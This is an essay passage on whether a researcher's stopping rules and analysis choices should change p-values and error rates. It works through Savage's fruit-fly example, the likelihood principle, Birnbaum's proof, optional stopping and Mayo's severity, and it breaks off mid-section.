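# Whether a Researcher's Intentions Help Define a Statistical Test

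## How the same data can belong to two different tests

A statistical hypothesis test is a procedure for judging whether data count against a hypothesis. Researchers in medicine, psychology, biology and many other fields use these tests to decide whether a pattern in their data, such as a difference between patients who took a drug and those who took a placebo, is larger than chance alone would readily produce. The result depends on the data and on facts about the researcher, including when they would have stopped collecting data, how many tests they tried, and which analysis they would have run if the data had come out differently. Some of these facts may be known only to the researcher, and statisticians and philosophers have disagreed since the mid-twentieth century about whether they should have any bearing on what the data show.

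### What a test consists of

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the statement a researcher tries to reject, which is often that there is no effect. It must be specific enough to yield probabilities. Lakens's textbook chapter *Using p-values to test a hypothesis* gives the example of two groups of students, one of which received an intervention. If the intervention does nothing, the difference between the groups' scores will vary around zero with a certain spread, and a researcher can ask how well the observed difference fits that distribution.

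A result's improbability is not enough to justify rejecting a null hypothesis. Phenomenal World's essay *Who cares about stopping rules?* (2018) begins with a reader who has bent a coin, or stuck putty on one side, and wants to know whether it is now biased. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Suppose it lands heads on all of 1,000 flips. A fair coin would do that with probability 0.5^1000, but it would produce any other sequence of 1,000 flips with exactly the same probability. If improbability were enough, every possible result would justify rejecting the null hypothesis.

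The test needs two changes. First, the researcher picks one feature of the result to look at, the *test statistic*, which here is the number of heads. The ordinary-looking sequences with about 500 heads then fall into large groups, and "all heads" is in a group of one. Second, because any exact count is improbable, the researcher calculates how often a fair coin gives the observed number of heads *or more*. A fair coin gives exactly 511 heads in 1,000 flips only about 2% of the time, but it gives 511 or more about 25% of the time, so 511 heads is not suspicious.

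That last figure is a *p-value*, the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. To compute it, the researcher adds up the probabilities of those results in the *sampling distribution*, which gives the probability of every result the procedure could have produced if the null hypothesis were true. "Extreme" can cover one direction only (a one-tailed test) or both (a two-tailed test, which would also count 489 heads or fewer). People often misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

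Ronald Fisher, who popularised p-values in the 1920s, treated them as a continuous measure of how compatible the data are with the null hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for how to act, in which the researcher sets a threshold beforehand, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is at or below it. The *Type I error rate* is how often a procedure would reject a true null hypothesis over imagined repetitions, and the threshold keeps it at or below 5%. This limits how often a researcher who follows the rule will go wrong in the long run but, as Lakens's chapter *Error control* explains, it doesn't give the probability that the hypothesis in any single study is true.

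Fisher's measure and Neyman and Pearson's rule both depend on results that did not occur. Nobody saw 512 heads, or 600, yet these results make up most of the 25%. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) notes that one can easily construct two statistical models that give the observed value the same probability and differ only over larger values, which nobody observed. The two models give different p-values. A p-value therefore requires a description of what could have happened, which the data alone do not supply.

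### Twelve flies and two p-values

The classic illustration comes from the statistician L. J. Savage (1962), who imagined a scientist finding 6 red-eyed fruit flies in a sample of 100. The scientist might have decided to examine 100 flies and count the red-eyed ones, or to keep sampling until 6 red-eyed flies had turned up, which happened to take 100. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, make the arithmetic easier to follow by using nine observations of one kind and three of the other. They refer readers to Lindley and Phillips (1976), in *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*, for more on the case.

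Suppose a researcher catches flies one at a time from a large population and notes the eye colour of each. Of the first twelve flies, nine have white eyes and three, including the twelfth, have red eyes. The null hypothesis is that the two colours are equally common. The test statistic is the number of white-eyed flies, and the test is one-tailed, so a higher number is a more extreme result.

Take first a researcher who planned to stop at twelve flies. If the colours are equally common, each of the 2^12 = 4,096 possible sequences of twelve colours is equally likely. The p-value is the share of those sequences with nine or more white-eyed flies. There are 220 ways to get exactly nine, 66 ways to get ten, 12 ways to get eleven and one way to get twelve:

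p = (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 = 299/4096 ≈ 0.073

Now take a researcher who planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly. This researcher could have finished after three flies or after thirty, and the number of white-eyed flies has no upper limit. For exactly nine, the third red-eyed fly must come twelfth and the other two must fall somewhere among the first eleven, which can happen in 55 ways. For exactly ten, the two earlier red-eyed flies fall among the first twelve, in 66 ways, and the whole sequence is thirteen flies long. The sum runs on without end:

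p = 55/4096 + 66/8192 + 78/16384 + 91/32768 + … = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033

A shortcut confirms the total. Nine or more white-eyed flies come before the third red-eyed one exactly when the first eleven flies include at most two with red eyes. Of the 2^11 = 2,048 sequences of eleven colours, 1 has no red-eyed fly, 11 have one and 55 have two, which makes 67. (Berger and Wolpert print 0.0338 for this p-value; the exact sum is 0.0327, the figure that the Bayesian econometrics textbook section *The likelihood principle* also gives.)

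| White-eyed flies | Probability if the plan was to stop at 12 flies | Probability if the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (observed) | 0.0537 | 0.0134 |
| 10 | 0.0161 | 0.0081 |
| 11 | 0.0029 | 0.0048 |
| 12 | 0.0002 | 0.0028 |
| 13 or more | impossible | 0.0037 |
| p-value | 0.0730 | 0.0327 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the researcher who planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly rejects the null hypothesis and the one who planned to stop after twelve flies does not, even though they caught the same flies in the same order.

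One might suspect that the difference lies in the top row of the table, since the observed count is four times as probable under the twelve-fly plan. That factor of four has nothing to do with eye colour, though. Write θ for the true proportion of white-eyed flies. The probability of the observed count under each plan, seen as a function of θ, is its *likelihood*:

- stopping at 12 flies: 220 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3
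- stopping at the third red-eyed fly: 55 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3

The numbers in front count the sequences that each plan allows to end with nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones. Stopping at the third red-eyed fly forces the last fly to be red-eyed, which is true of only a quarter of the 220 sequences. The part that contains θ is the same under both plans, so these numbers cancel when we compare how well the data fit two values of θ. A population with three-quarters white-eyed flies makes these data about 4.8 times as probable as an evenly divided one does, whichever plan the researcher followed. Berger and Wolpert hold that proportional likelihoods carry the same information about θ, which is known as the likelihood principle. Anyone who accepts it must regard the gap between 0.073 and 0.033 as an artefact of the method.

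The difference between the two tests does not depend on a small sample or a one-tailed test. Phenomenal World gives a two-tailed example in which a coin lands heads 14 times and tails 6 times, with the last flip being tails. The p-value is about 0.115 if the plan was to flip 20 times, and about 0.032 if the plan was to flip until the sixth tail. Under the second plan, a fair coin should give about six heads, so 14 is eight more than expected. No run can have eight fewer than expected, so only results with 14 or more heads count toward the p-value. The plans also allow different results, since only the 20-flip plan can produce nine heads and eleven tails, and only the sixth-tail plan can produce eight heads and six tails.

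Statisticians call a rule that decides when data collection ends a *stopping rule*. Each stopping rule has its own list of possible results, and so its own sampling distribution, p-value and Type I error rate. In this sense the same twelve flies belong to two different tests. With a threshold of 0.05, the twelve-fly plan leads to rejection only at ten or more white-eyed flies, which would happen in about 1.9% of repetitions if the null hypothesis were true. The plan of stopping at the third red-eyed fly leads to rejection at nine or more, which would happen in about 3.3% of repetitions under the same hypothesis.

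### More than one test

In the fly example there is one test, and the uncertainty is over which. A second complication arises when a researcher runs several tests on different questions. Each may have a 5% chance of rejecting its null hypothesis if that hypothesis is true, but the chance that at least one of them does so is larger. The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one rejection among a set of tests whose null hypotheses are all true. If the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another, it is easy to work out. A single test avoids a false rejection with probability 0.95. All k tests avoid one with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The familywise error rate is whatever remains:

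1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a researcher tests true null hypotheses at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 0.098 for two independent tests and 0.642 for twenty. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of two tests needs a p-value of 0.025 or less.

Researchers can run such a set of tests without planning to. *Analysis of variance* is a routine method for comparing the averages of several groups. When a study varies two things at once, such as a drug and a dose, the standard analysis contains three tests: one for each factor and one for whether the effect of one depends on the other. Many researchers who run the analysis don't realise this. The chapter *Hidden Multiplicity in Multiway ANOVA* gives the familywise error rate as 0.14 for a researcher who starts with no particular hypothesis and wants to see what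 turns up.

The formula for independent tests does not apply when tests share data. Lakens simulated a researcher who compares two groups of 100 people with no true difference between them and checks the p-value five times as the data come in. Five independent tests would have a familywise error rate of about 23%. The simulated rate was lower, at 14%, because each check includes all the data from earlier checks, so their results are correlated. This is still nearly three times the 5% that the researcher would normally state.

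### Where a private aim can enter

A researcher's intentions can affect the calculation by determining when to stop collecting data, which tests to run and report, and which analysis they would have used had the data looked different.

The flies show that the decision to stop matters even when the researcher has a clear plan, but most real stopping is less orderly. Savage describes an experimenter who admits to having stopped at 6 red-eyed flies in 100 because he felt he had enough data to overthrow a popular theory, which predicted that only about 1% of the flies would have red eyes. He never fixed a number of flies, so the sampling distribution would have to include every other point at which he might have felt satisfied. In *optional stopping*, which is more deliberate, the researcher tests repeatedly as data arrive and stops after getting the desired result. In one of Lakens's simulations,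 again with no true effect, the p-value dipped below 0.05 when each group had reached 83 people, then drifted back up. A researcher who checked after every participant and stopped at that dip could publish a significant result. Given unlimited time and money, a researcher who keeps testing this way is certain to get a significant result eventually.

A researcher can also have a flexible stopping rule without knowing it. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, tell a story about Bob, a data scientist who has tossed a coin 10,000 times. His colleague Alice asks what he would have done if the first 5,000 tosses had included more than 4,800 tails. He would have stopped, of course. Then his sample size was never fixed at 10,000, Alice points out, since in some repetitions of the experiment it would have been 5,000. Bob had simply computed a p-value for a plan he did not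 have. The error is tiny in this instance, because a fair coin almost never produces 4,800 tails in 5,000 tosses, but Alice has a less comfortable question for him later on. He collects 5,000 observations without peeking and gets a p-value of 0.04. Would he have collected more if it had been 0.055? (Ramdas and Wang use the story to recommend e-values, a different measure of evidence that lets a researcher go on sampling without this worry.)

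Selective reporting also brings in the researcher's aims, because they influence which tests readers see. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, gives the example of a researcher who tests twenty null hypotheses, finds that only the thirteenth test is significant, and reports only that one. Readers see a single test with a *nominal error rate* of 0.05, the Type I error rate stated for the reported test by itself. The familywise error rate for all twenty tests is 0.642. Researchers use the term *p-hacking* for running several tests and reporting only those with the desired result, without correction. It can involve dropping inconvenient participants, adding or removing control variables, or switching to a different outcome measure when the original one doesn't give the desired result.

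The remaining case is the hardest to pin down, because the researcher may run exactly one test and report it faithfully. Psychologists often measure aggression by letting participants choose how loud and how long a blast of noise a competitor will hear. Lakens cites a review by Malte Elson and colleagues of 130 publications that used this task, which turned the noise blasts into a score in 157 different ways. Some teams may have computed several scores and kept the best, which is ordinary p-hacking. But a team might instead glance at the data, notice that the groups seem to differ in loudness, and test only loudness. Had the groups seemed to differ in duration, it would have tested duration. Because the team ran only one test, the k in the familywise formula appears to be 1. Yet over repetitions of the study it would reject a true null hypothesis more than 5% of the time, since it would always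 test whichever score looked promising.

Once someone has described the possible results and the tests that could have followed from them, everyone will calculate the same p-value and error rate. Those numbers change if the description includes the researcher's plan to stop at the third red-eyed fly, the nineteen tests left in a drawer or the analysis that a team would have run on different data. People disagree about which of these, if any, are part of the test.

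## The objection: evidence should not depend on what is in a researcher's head

Anyone can count the flies that a researcher caught, but the plan to stop at the third red-eyed one existed only in the researcher's mind. On one view, only the flies are evidence about eye colour. Philosophers use the name *argument from intentions* for the objection that standard tests make evidence depend on a researcher's private plans. Many of those who make it are Bayesians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as data come in. They conclude that scientists should stop using p-values and Type I error rates as measures of evidence.

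### Barnard's argument and its two claims

The argument goes back to the British statistician George Barnard, who put it to Savage in conversation in 1952. Savage retold it at a 1959 meeting in London, and Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962) published the proceedings as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Barnard reasoned that when data arrive one observation at a time, the design of the experiment amounts to what the experimenter intended to do. That intention is "locked up inside his head", so the people who have to judge the experiment have no access to it.

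Savage at first thought it a scandal that a statistician could hold something "so patently wrong" as the idea that the stopping rule is irrelevant to the evidence. By 1959 he could "scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right". But he told the meeting that he had never been comfortable with Barnard's reason for the idea and was not advancing that reason himself.

The argument contains two logically independent claims, so Savage could accept one without the other. The first is that outsiders cannot know what the researcher intended, and the second is that the intention would be irrelevant even if they did. A jury may be unable to find out whether a witness took a bribe, but the bribe would still affect what the testimony is worth. And if a stopping plan has no bearing on the evidence, that is true even when the researcher publicly announced the plan in advance.

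Sprenger (2009), in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, argues that nobody could ever prove that a researcher had misreported her plan. He imagines a malicious experimenter who has run 46 trials with 29 successes and wants to reject the null hypothesis that success and failure are equally likely. If she planned to run 46 trials, the p-value is 0.052. She could fake some data, but failed replications might expose her. It is safer to report that she had planned to stop at the seventeenth failure, which lowers the p-value to 0.036. Other philosophers think intentions are easier to check than Sprenger suggests. He also doubts that honest researchers could state their full stopping rule, since it would have to cover funds running out and equipment breaking down, with a probability for each.

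The objection reached psychologists through Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*. They wrote that ignoring stopping rules "restores a simplicity and freedom to experimental design". Wagenmakers (2007), in *A Practical Solution to the Pervasive Problems of p Values*, criticizes p-values for depending on intentions that may be unknown. John Kruschke, who wrote the textbook *Doing Bayesian Data Analysis*, puts more weight on the intentions being irrelevant. Experimenters take care that their plans cannot influence how a coin lands, so he finds it odd to let those plans influence what they conclude about the coin from the flips.

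The best case that a researcher's intentions are irrelevant is a story in Berger and Wolpert. A scientist brings a statistician 100 observations and wants to test whether the true average is zero. The observed average is 2 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical chance variation of an average), and the usual two-tailed test rejects at 1.96. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant. The scientist says he would have taken another 100 observations. His plan therefore gave him two chances to reject, and to keep the Type I error rate at 5% he needs 2.18 standard errors in each test. His average is only 2 standard errors from zero, so he must collect the second batch.

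Suppose that the average of all 200 observations is 2.1 standard errors from zero. This is not significant, but it would have been if the scientist had not paused halfway to do a calculation. Suppose instead that it is 2.2. The statistician again asks what he would have done if the result had not been significant, and he answers that he would have taken another 100 observations if his grant had been renewed. The statistician now cannot reach a verdict until the funding agency decides, because the result is significant only if the agency turns him down.

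The scientist answers every question truthfully, and Berger and Wolpert don't blame the statistician for asking, since anyone who uses error rates has to ask these questions. They object that the answers should not matter. They extend this objection from when to stop collecting data to which analysis to run, using an experiment with two treatments and a control group. The first treatment did not differ significantly from the control, even at a threshold of 0.1. The experimenter then pooled the second treatment with the control, reasoning that it probably did nothing, and the difference between the first treatment and the pooled group was significant at 0.02. A reader who wants to know the error rate has to guess whether the experimenter had planned to pool them from the start.

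The statistician John Pratt told a story in which intentions play almost no part. An experimenter took 25 measurements, all between 72 and 99, on an instrument that read only up to 100. If a reading had reached 100, he would have switched to a second instrument with a higher range. The next day he learned that the second instrument had been broken. His statistician told him that the analysis had to change, because readings above 100 would have gone unrecorded. The experimenter was outraged that the condition of an instrument he never used could alter what his measurements showed. He was objecting to an analysis that depended on results that did not happen, and a researcher's plans are only one of the things that determine what those results could have been.

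### The premises

The philosopher Jonathan Livengood, in *Counting Experiments*, sets the argument out so that each step is open to inspection. His example is a pollster who wants to know whether support for a candidate differs from 50%. The pollster might interview 50 voters and stop, or interview voters until 19 have supported the candidate. If the fiftieth voter turns out to be the nineteenth supporter, only the second plan leads to rejection at the 0.05 threshold, as with the flies. In brief, the argument runs:

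1. Experiments that differ only in their stopping rule differ only in what the experimenters intended.
2. Experiments that differ only in what the experimenters intended provide the same evidence.
3. So experiments that differ only in their stopping rule provide the same evidence.

The first premise may seem to conflict with a concession by the Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach that a stopping rule can occasionally be informative. Livengood replies that in those cases the experiments also differ in something else, such as the population sampled. Howson and Urbach themselves deny that the scientist's intention to stop has any "inductive significance". Another difficulty is that a stopping rule need not be an intention. A counting machine that switches itself off at the third red-eyed fly follows a stopping rule whatever the person who turned it on intended. The sampling distribution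 is the same as for a researcher who planned to stop there, so someone who thinks the rule irrelevant in both cases needs a reason that doesn't depend on what is in the researcher's head.

Most of the dispute is over the second premise. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends error rates, objects that nearly everything about an experiment, including its sample size, reflects somebody's intentions. Livengood thinks this overlooks a difference between sample size and stopping rules. A poll with fifty interviews has a sample size of fifty no matter how many were planned, whereas he takes a stopping rule to be nothing more than an intention.

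He then argues for the second premise, which he thinks needs support. Intentions lead people to act, but once their actions are fixed, their intentions make no difference to which experiment took place. Two experiments that differ only in intention are therefore the same experiment, and one experiment cannot have two evidential values.

Livengood rejects the starting point of this defence. He argues that experiments are artifacts, things that people make on purpose, and that purposes can matter to what an artifact is. A meteoroid that random collisions have knocked into the shape of a statue is still not a statue. His test case is a pair of pollsters who work together with different plans. If experiments are like statues, the pollsters' different intentions can make for two experiments even though all the interviews are the same. An anonymous referee pointed out that even if someone persuaded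 us that an experiment performed in a red hat is a different experiment from one performed in a blue hat, we would still think hats irrelevant to the evidence. Livengood agrees. His argument removes one reason to accept the second premise without showing that the premise is false, and he adds that anyone who wants to keep it needs another argument.

### The likelihood principle

Bayesians have such an argument, which rests on the *likelihood principle* and does not mention intentions. According to this principle, given a model, the evidence in the data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. Results with proportional likelihoods, like the twelve flies under their two plans, therefore provide the same evidence about the unknown quantity θ.

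What happened with the flies happens with nearly every stopping rule. Gandenberger (2018), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, shows why. Suppose that a researcher decides after each observation whether to continue, and that the decision depends on nothing except the data so far. The probability of the complete record is then a product of two parts:

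(probability of the observations, given θ) × (probability of continuing each time and then stopping)

The second part does not contain θ, so it has the same value for every hypothesis. Under Bayes's rule, the probability of a hypothesis after the data (its *posterior* probability) equals its probability beforehand (its *prior*) multiplied by the probability it gives the data, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. The second part therefore appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels. Suppose someone thinks it equally probable that half or three-quarters of the flies have white eyes. After nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones, the three-quarters hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.83 under either plan. The calculation is 0.258 / (0.258 + 0.054) for the twelve-fly plan and 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.013) for the plan of stopping at the third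 red-eyed fly.

This derivation will not persuade anyone who refuses to assign probabilities to hypotheses. The statistician Allan Birnbaum caused a stir in 1962 by deriving the likelihood principle from two other principles that many non-Bayesians accepted.

The first, *sufficiency*, is that two results of an experiment provide the same evidence if they share a sufficient summary. A summary is sufficient if, once we know it, the probability of the details it omits does not depend on θ. The number of white-eyed flies among twelve is sufficient because, if nine of them have white eyes, every order in which those nine could have turned up is equally probable whatever the population is like.

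The second principle, *conditionality*, is that evidence should not depend on experiments that could have been run but were not. In Berger and Wolpert's example, a researcher tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send a substance to a laboratory in New York or one in California. If the coin selects California, the evidence comes only from the Californian result, and the accuracy of the New York laboratory is irrelevant.

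Now apply both to the flies. A researcher tosses a coin to choose between stopping at twelve flies and stopping at the third red-eyed fly, and ends up with nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones. Given those numbers, the probability that the coin chose the twelve-fly plan is

220 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 / [220 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 + 55 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3] = 220/275 = 0.8

Because θ cancels, a summary that leaves out which plan the coin chose is still sufficient. By sufficiency, nine and three is the same evidence whether the coin landed heads or tails. By conditionality, nine and three after heads is the same evidence as nine and three from the twelve-fly experiment alone, and nine and three after tails is the same evidence as nine and three from the other experiment alone. So nine and three is the same evidence from either experiment. The same argument works for any two results with proportional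 likelihoods.

Statisticians still argue about this proof. Mayo objects that its two premises, sufficiency and conditionality, need different sampling distributions. For someone who uses p-values, sufficiency applies to the whole experiment, including the coin toss, but conditionality requires the distribution of only the experiment that actually took place, and no p-value can satisfy both. Gandenberger published a new proof in 2015 to avoid earlier objections, but Livengood disputes that one too. Birnbaum himself gave up the likelihood principle. Mayo (2013) recounts that he came to think likelihoods offer no way to appraise and control the "probabilities of erroneous interpretations".

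### The persistent experimenter

Optional stopping is a concrete example of Birnbaum's worry. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how often a researcher who keeps testing would get a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. In their basic case, the researcher draws observations from a normal distribution with a known spread, tests after each one at the 0.05 threshold, and stops at the first significant result.

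| Number of tests so far | Chance of having rejected a true null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance rises towards 100%, though very slowly, because the average, measured in standard errors, keeps wandering and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. A footnote in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* describes a simulation of slightly more patient researchers, who first test at 10 observations and then after every new one up to 1,000. About 46% of them got a significant result, and half of those who did needed no more than 56 observations.

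*Blogging the likelihood principle* (2012), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, illustrates what the likelihood principle implies. One researcher planned to take 169 observations and found an average 1.96 standard errors from zero. Another kept sampling until the average was 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happened at observation 169. The likelihoods are proportional, so under the principle both researchers have the same evidence against the null hypothesis. But by the figures above, the second researcher's method would have rejected a true null hypothesis by that point in roughly 40% of repetitions.

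The medical statistician Peter Armitage had raised this problem at the 1959 meeting. He agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. If a man deliberately stops when his data have strayed far enough from the hypothesis, Armitage said, "thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Savage had already conceded in his lecture that an experimenter can reach a significant result this way, but he thought this only shows that a significance level is a poor guide to the strength of evidence. He held that even an experimenter's publicly admitted intention to persist "does not change the import of his experience". Because the experimenter in this example has admitted his intention, Savage's position here cannot rest on the claim that intentions are unknowable.

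Barnard, who had started the debate, was less sure by then. He still thought the stopping rule irrelevant when choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but he now thought it mattered when testing whether the data agree with a single hypothesis. Suppose somebody sets out to demonstrate extrasensory perception and vows to continue until the results reach a significance level of one in ten thousand. Knowing this, Barnard would ignore the success rate and look at how long it took, and he would treat a very long run as very weak evidence. Savage replied that the alternatives in this case are clear enough, since a person with such powers would presumably score a little above chance. He also asked how the original argument could hold only sometimes. This is a good question, because the argument that intentions are locked up in the experimenter's head applies whether or not anyone has specified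 an alternative.

### What Bayesians reply to Armitage

Savage's main answer to Armitage was that nobody can be sure of getting data that support a false conclusion by continuing to sample, just as nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine. He gave the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to convince you that the urn is mostly red draws balls, replacing each one, until the data are more than ten times as probable if it is mostly red as if it is mostly black. Each red ball multiplies this ratio by three and each black ball divides it by three, so they need to draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is in fact mostly black, the chance of ever doing so is 1/27.

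The same reasoning gives a general bound. Collect all the sequences of draws at which the zealot would stop and declare success. Each is at least ten times as probable under the favoured hypothesis as under the other one. Their probabilities under the favoured hypothesis cannot add up to more than 1, so under the other they cannot add up to more than 1/10. This holds for any stopping rule, and nobody has to ask the zealot about his plans. (The bound is also a probability of error over results that might have occurred, so Savage was using a frequentist kind of guarantee to reassure a frequentist.)

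Armitage's example is harder because the rival to the null hypothesis is a whole range of values. Savage considered a Bayesian whose prior spreads broadly around zero, and a zealot who wants to convince this Bayesian that the true average is positive when it is negative. The bound of one in ten still holds, but only as an average over the negative values that the Bayesian thought possible. If the true average is only very slightly below zero, a determined zealot is almost sure to succeed. Savage replied that the Bayesian had been very sure beforehand that the true value was not so close to zero. In a similar defence, Sprenger cites a later theorem by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), which shows that an experimenter who stops only when the posterior probability of a hypothesis has risen above some threshold has a substantial chance of never stopping.

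These guarantees fail for the flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over all values from minus to plus infinity and so does not add up to 1. Bayesians often use it when they want the data to dominate. With this prior, the 95% posterior interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed average. An experimenter who stops only when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero will therefore always produce an interval that excludes zero, even if the true value is zero. Mayo emphasizes this problem, and Error Statistics (2025) notes that such a Bayesian is certain to end up giving a true null hypothesis a low probability. Berger and Wolpert admit that the experimenter has honestly led the Bayesian to this view.

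They reply that someone who takes zero seriously as a possibility should not have a flat prior. Suppose a Bayesian puts a probability of one half on the true average being exactly zero and spreads the other half around zero with a variance of 10. The experimenter stops after 10,000 observations with an average three standard errors from zero, for a p-value of about 0.003. By Berger and Wolpert's formula, the posterior probability that the true average is exactly zero is about 0.78, so the data have raised the Bayesian's confidence in the null hypothesis. After that many observations, three standard errors is only 0.03, and an average that close to zero is more likely if the true average is zero than if it could be anywhere within several units of zero. Statisticians call this disagreement with the p-value Lindley's paradox. If zero was never a special candidate, Berger and Wolpert see nothing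 wrong with betting on values close to the observed average.

David Cox, another statistician at the 1959 meeting, thought that a prior of this kind changes the question. Someone who asks whether the data are consistent with zero does not want to rule out values very close to zero in advance, but a prior that spreads its other half widely gives those values almost no probability. Savage granted that his simple priors were often poor descriptions of what people believe. He did not think this was a reason to go back to tail areas (the probabilities of more extreme results that make up a p-value), which no prior can justify. Howson and Urbach, quoted by Sprenger, say more bluntly that there is "no case whatever for the Bayesian to answer" unless the critic can derive an absurdity in Bayesian terms.

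I find neither side's intuition decisive, but the exchange shows how much of the protection comes from the prior. A prior is also a private opinion, which Savage called "usually conspicuously personal and vague", so Bayesians who object that tests depend on what is in a researcher's head make their own calculations depend on someone's beliefs. Berger and Wolpert answer that readers can at least see the prior and replace it with their own, and Sprenger adds that researchers can report the force of the data separately from it. That separation works completely for two specific hypotheses, such as Savage's two urns, but for a range of hypotheses, as in Armitage's example, even the force of the data depends on how the prior spreads belief over the range.

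### Stopping rules that tell a Bayesian something

Bayesians consider a stopping rule irrelevant only when the decision to stop depends on θ solely through the data, so that its probability cancels in Bayes's rule. Such a stopping rule is called *noninformative*. Berger and Wolpert describe an experiment that appears to violate this condition. A quantity θ is either 0.49 or 0.51. Observations arrive about once a second if it is 0.49 and about once an hour if it is 0.51, and the experimenter stops at the first observation after a minute has passed. Someone told only that there were 60 observations would very much want to know whether they took one minute or two and a half days. Treating the arrival times as data resolves the problem, because once they are in the likelihood, the stopping rule provides no further information about θ. Berger and Wolpert think that truly informative rules are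 rare.

Gandenberger describes a more ordinary way for a stopping rule to become informative. A scientist, Mammona, tests a drug made by a company whose stock she owns. She keeps treating patients until the results favour the drug to a certain degree or she runs out of money at 1,000 patients. Another scientist, Charis, treats 100 patients and stops. Mammona's rule is biased, but it depends only on the data, so by itself it is noninformative. Suppose, though, that Krino, the regulator, suspects Mammona of having run a pilot study that she did not report. He reasons that she would be unlikely to risk a biased rule unless the pilot had gone badly. Krino can then learn something about the drug from her choice of rule that he could not learn from her reported data, though Mammona learns nothing new from it.

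Here the stopping rule matters as a clue to data that somebody has hidden. The likelihood principle concerns the evidence in all the data, so it never excused anyone from considering hidden results. A researcher who reports one significant test out of twenty and hides the other nineteen has withheld results, and a Bayesian who learns of this should want to see them. The principle leaves out only the researcher's plan to run those tests.

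Berger and Wolpert allow that a Bayesian who hears that an experimenter plans to sample until zero is excluded might guess that the experimenter thinks zero plausible, and so might give zero a higher prior probability. They insist that this changes only the prior, not what the data mean. Lindsey (1997) would instead include intentions that reflect the experimenter's prior knowledge in the likelihood function.

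Gandenberger also argues that a noninformative rule can affect what a Bayesian should *do*, even when it leaves every posterior probability unchanged. Krino deals with many scientists, who will learn how he treats their results. Suppose he must announce beforehand how strong the evidence has to be for approval, with one cutoff for fixed-size experiments like Charis's and another for experiments like Mammona's. Mammona then chooses the design that gives her the better chance of approval. If Krino allows her design at the same cutoff, he will approve more useless drugs and also more good ones. He does best to demand stronger evidence from her design whenever the extra bad approvals outweigh the extra good ones, weighted by how probable he thinks each kind of drug is and how much each outcome matters to him. In those cases he may even set her cutoff at infinity, which means refusing to consider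 such experiments.

Regulators who use standard tests often refuse such trials too, because the error rate is too high. Sprenger would accept this refusal at the planning stage, where he thinks stopping rules and error probabilities matter to everyone. He would reject the idea that Mammona's data, once collected, are weaker evidence than Charis's. *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments* (1999) makes the related argument that knowing the stopping rule helps in assessing how well a planned experiment can be expected to discriminate between hypotheses. A Bayesian can agree with all of this and still hold that, if Mammona and Charis happened to treat the same patients with the same outcomes, Krino should draw exactly the same conclusions about the drug from either trial.

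## First remedy: audit how the test was really carried out

On Deborah Mayo's view, Krino should not draw the same conclusions from the two trials. Even if Mammona and Charis treated the same patients with the same outcomes, Mammona's results are weaker evidence because her method would more often have made a useless drug look good, whether or not she wanted the drug to succeed. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Mayo agrees with the critics that stopping plans and searches affect the result of a standard test, but she denies that this lets private intentions into the evidence. She argues that a stopping plan changes the test's ability to catch a mistake, and that researchers should check that ability before they trust the result. She calls this approach *error statistics*.

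### Severity

Mayo's measure of that ability is *severity*. A silent smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire if it would have gone off in one, but it is no evidence if its battery is flat. Similarly, Mayo (2004) argues in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* that data are a good indication that an error is absent if the test did not detect the error but very probably would have if it existed. A claim passes a severe test when it agrees with the data and would probably have fared worse if it were false.

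This probability is easy to calculate for a simple test. Suppose 100 observations have an average of 2, with a standard error of 1, and a researcher wants to claim that the true average is above 1. The severity for this claim is the probability that the observed average would have been below 2 if the true average were exactly 1, where the claim is only just false.

| Claim about the true average | Severity, given an observed average of 2 |
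|---|---|
| above 0 | 0.98 |
| above 1 | 0.84 |
| above 2 | 0.50 |
| above 3 | 0.16 |

The same observations are a severe test of the claim that the true average is above 0 and a very poor test of the claim that it is above 3. Mayo (2012), in *StatSci and PhilSci*, uses these figures to measure how well the test has probed a particular inference, not the probability that the inference is true.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, a review of Mayo's 2018 book, explains that her account combines a weak principle and a strong one. The weak principle, the *minimal severity requirement*, is that data do not support a claim if the method had little or no chance of finding the claim false even if it was. Mayo calls such a result BENT, for "bad evidence, no test". The strong principle is that a claim gains support if it survives a test that would probably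 have exposed its flaws.

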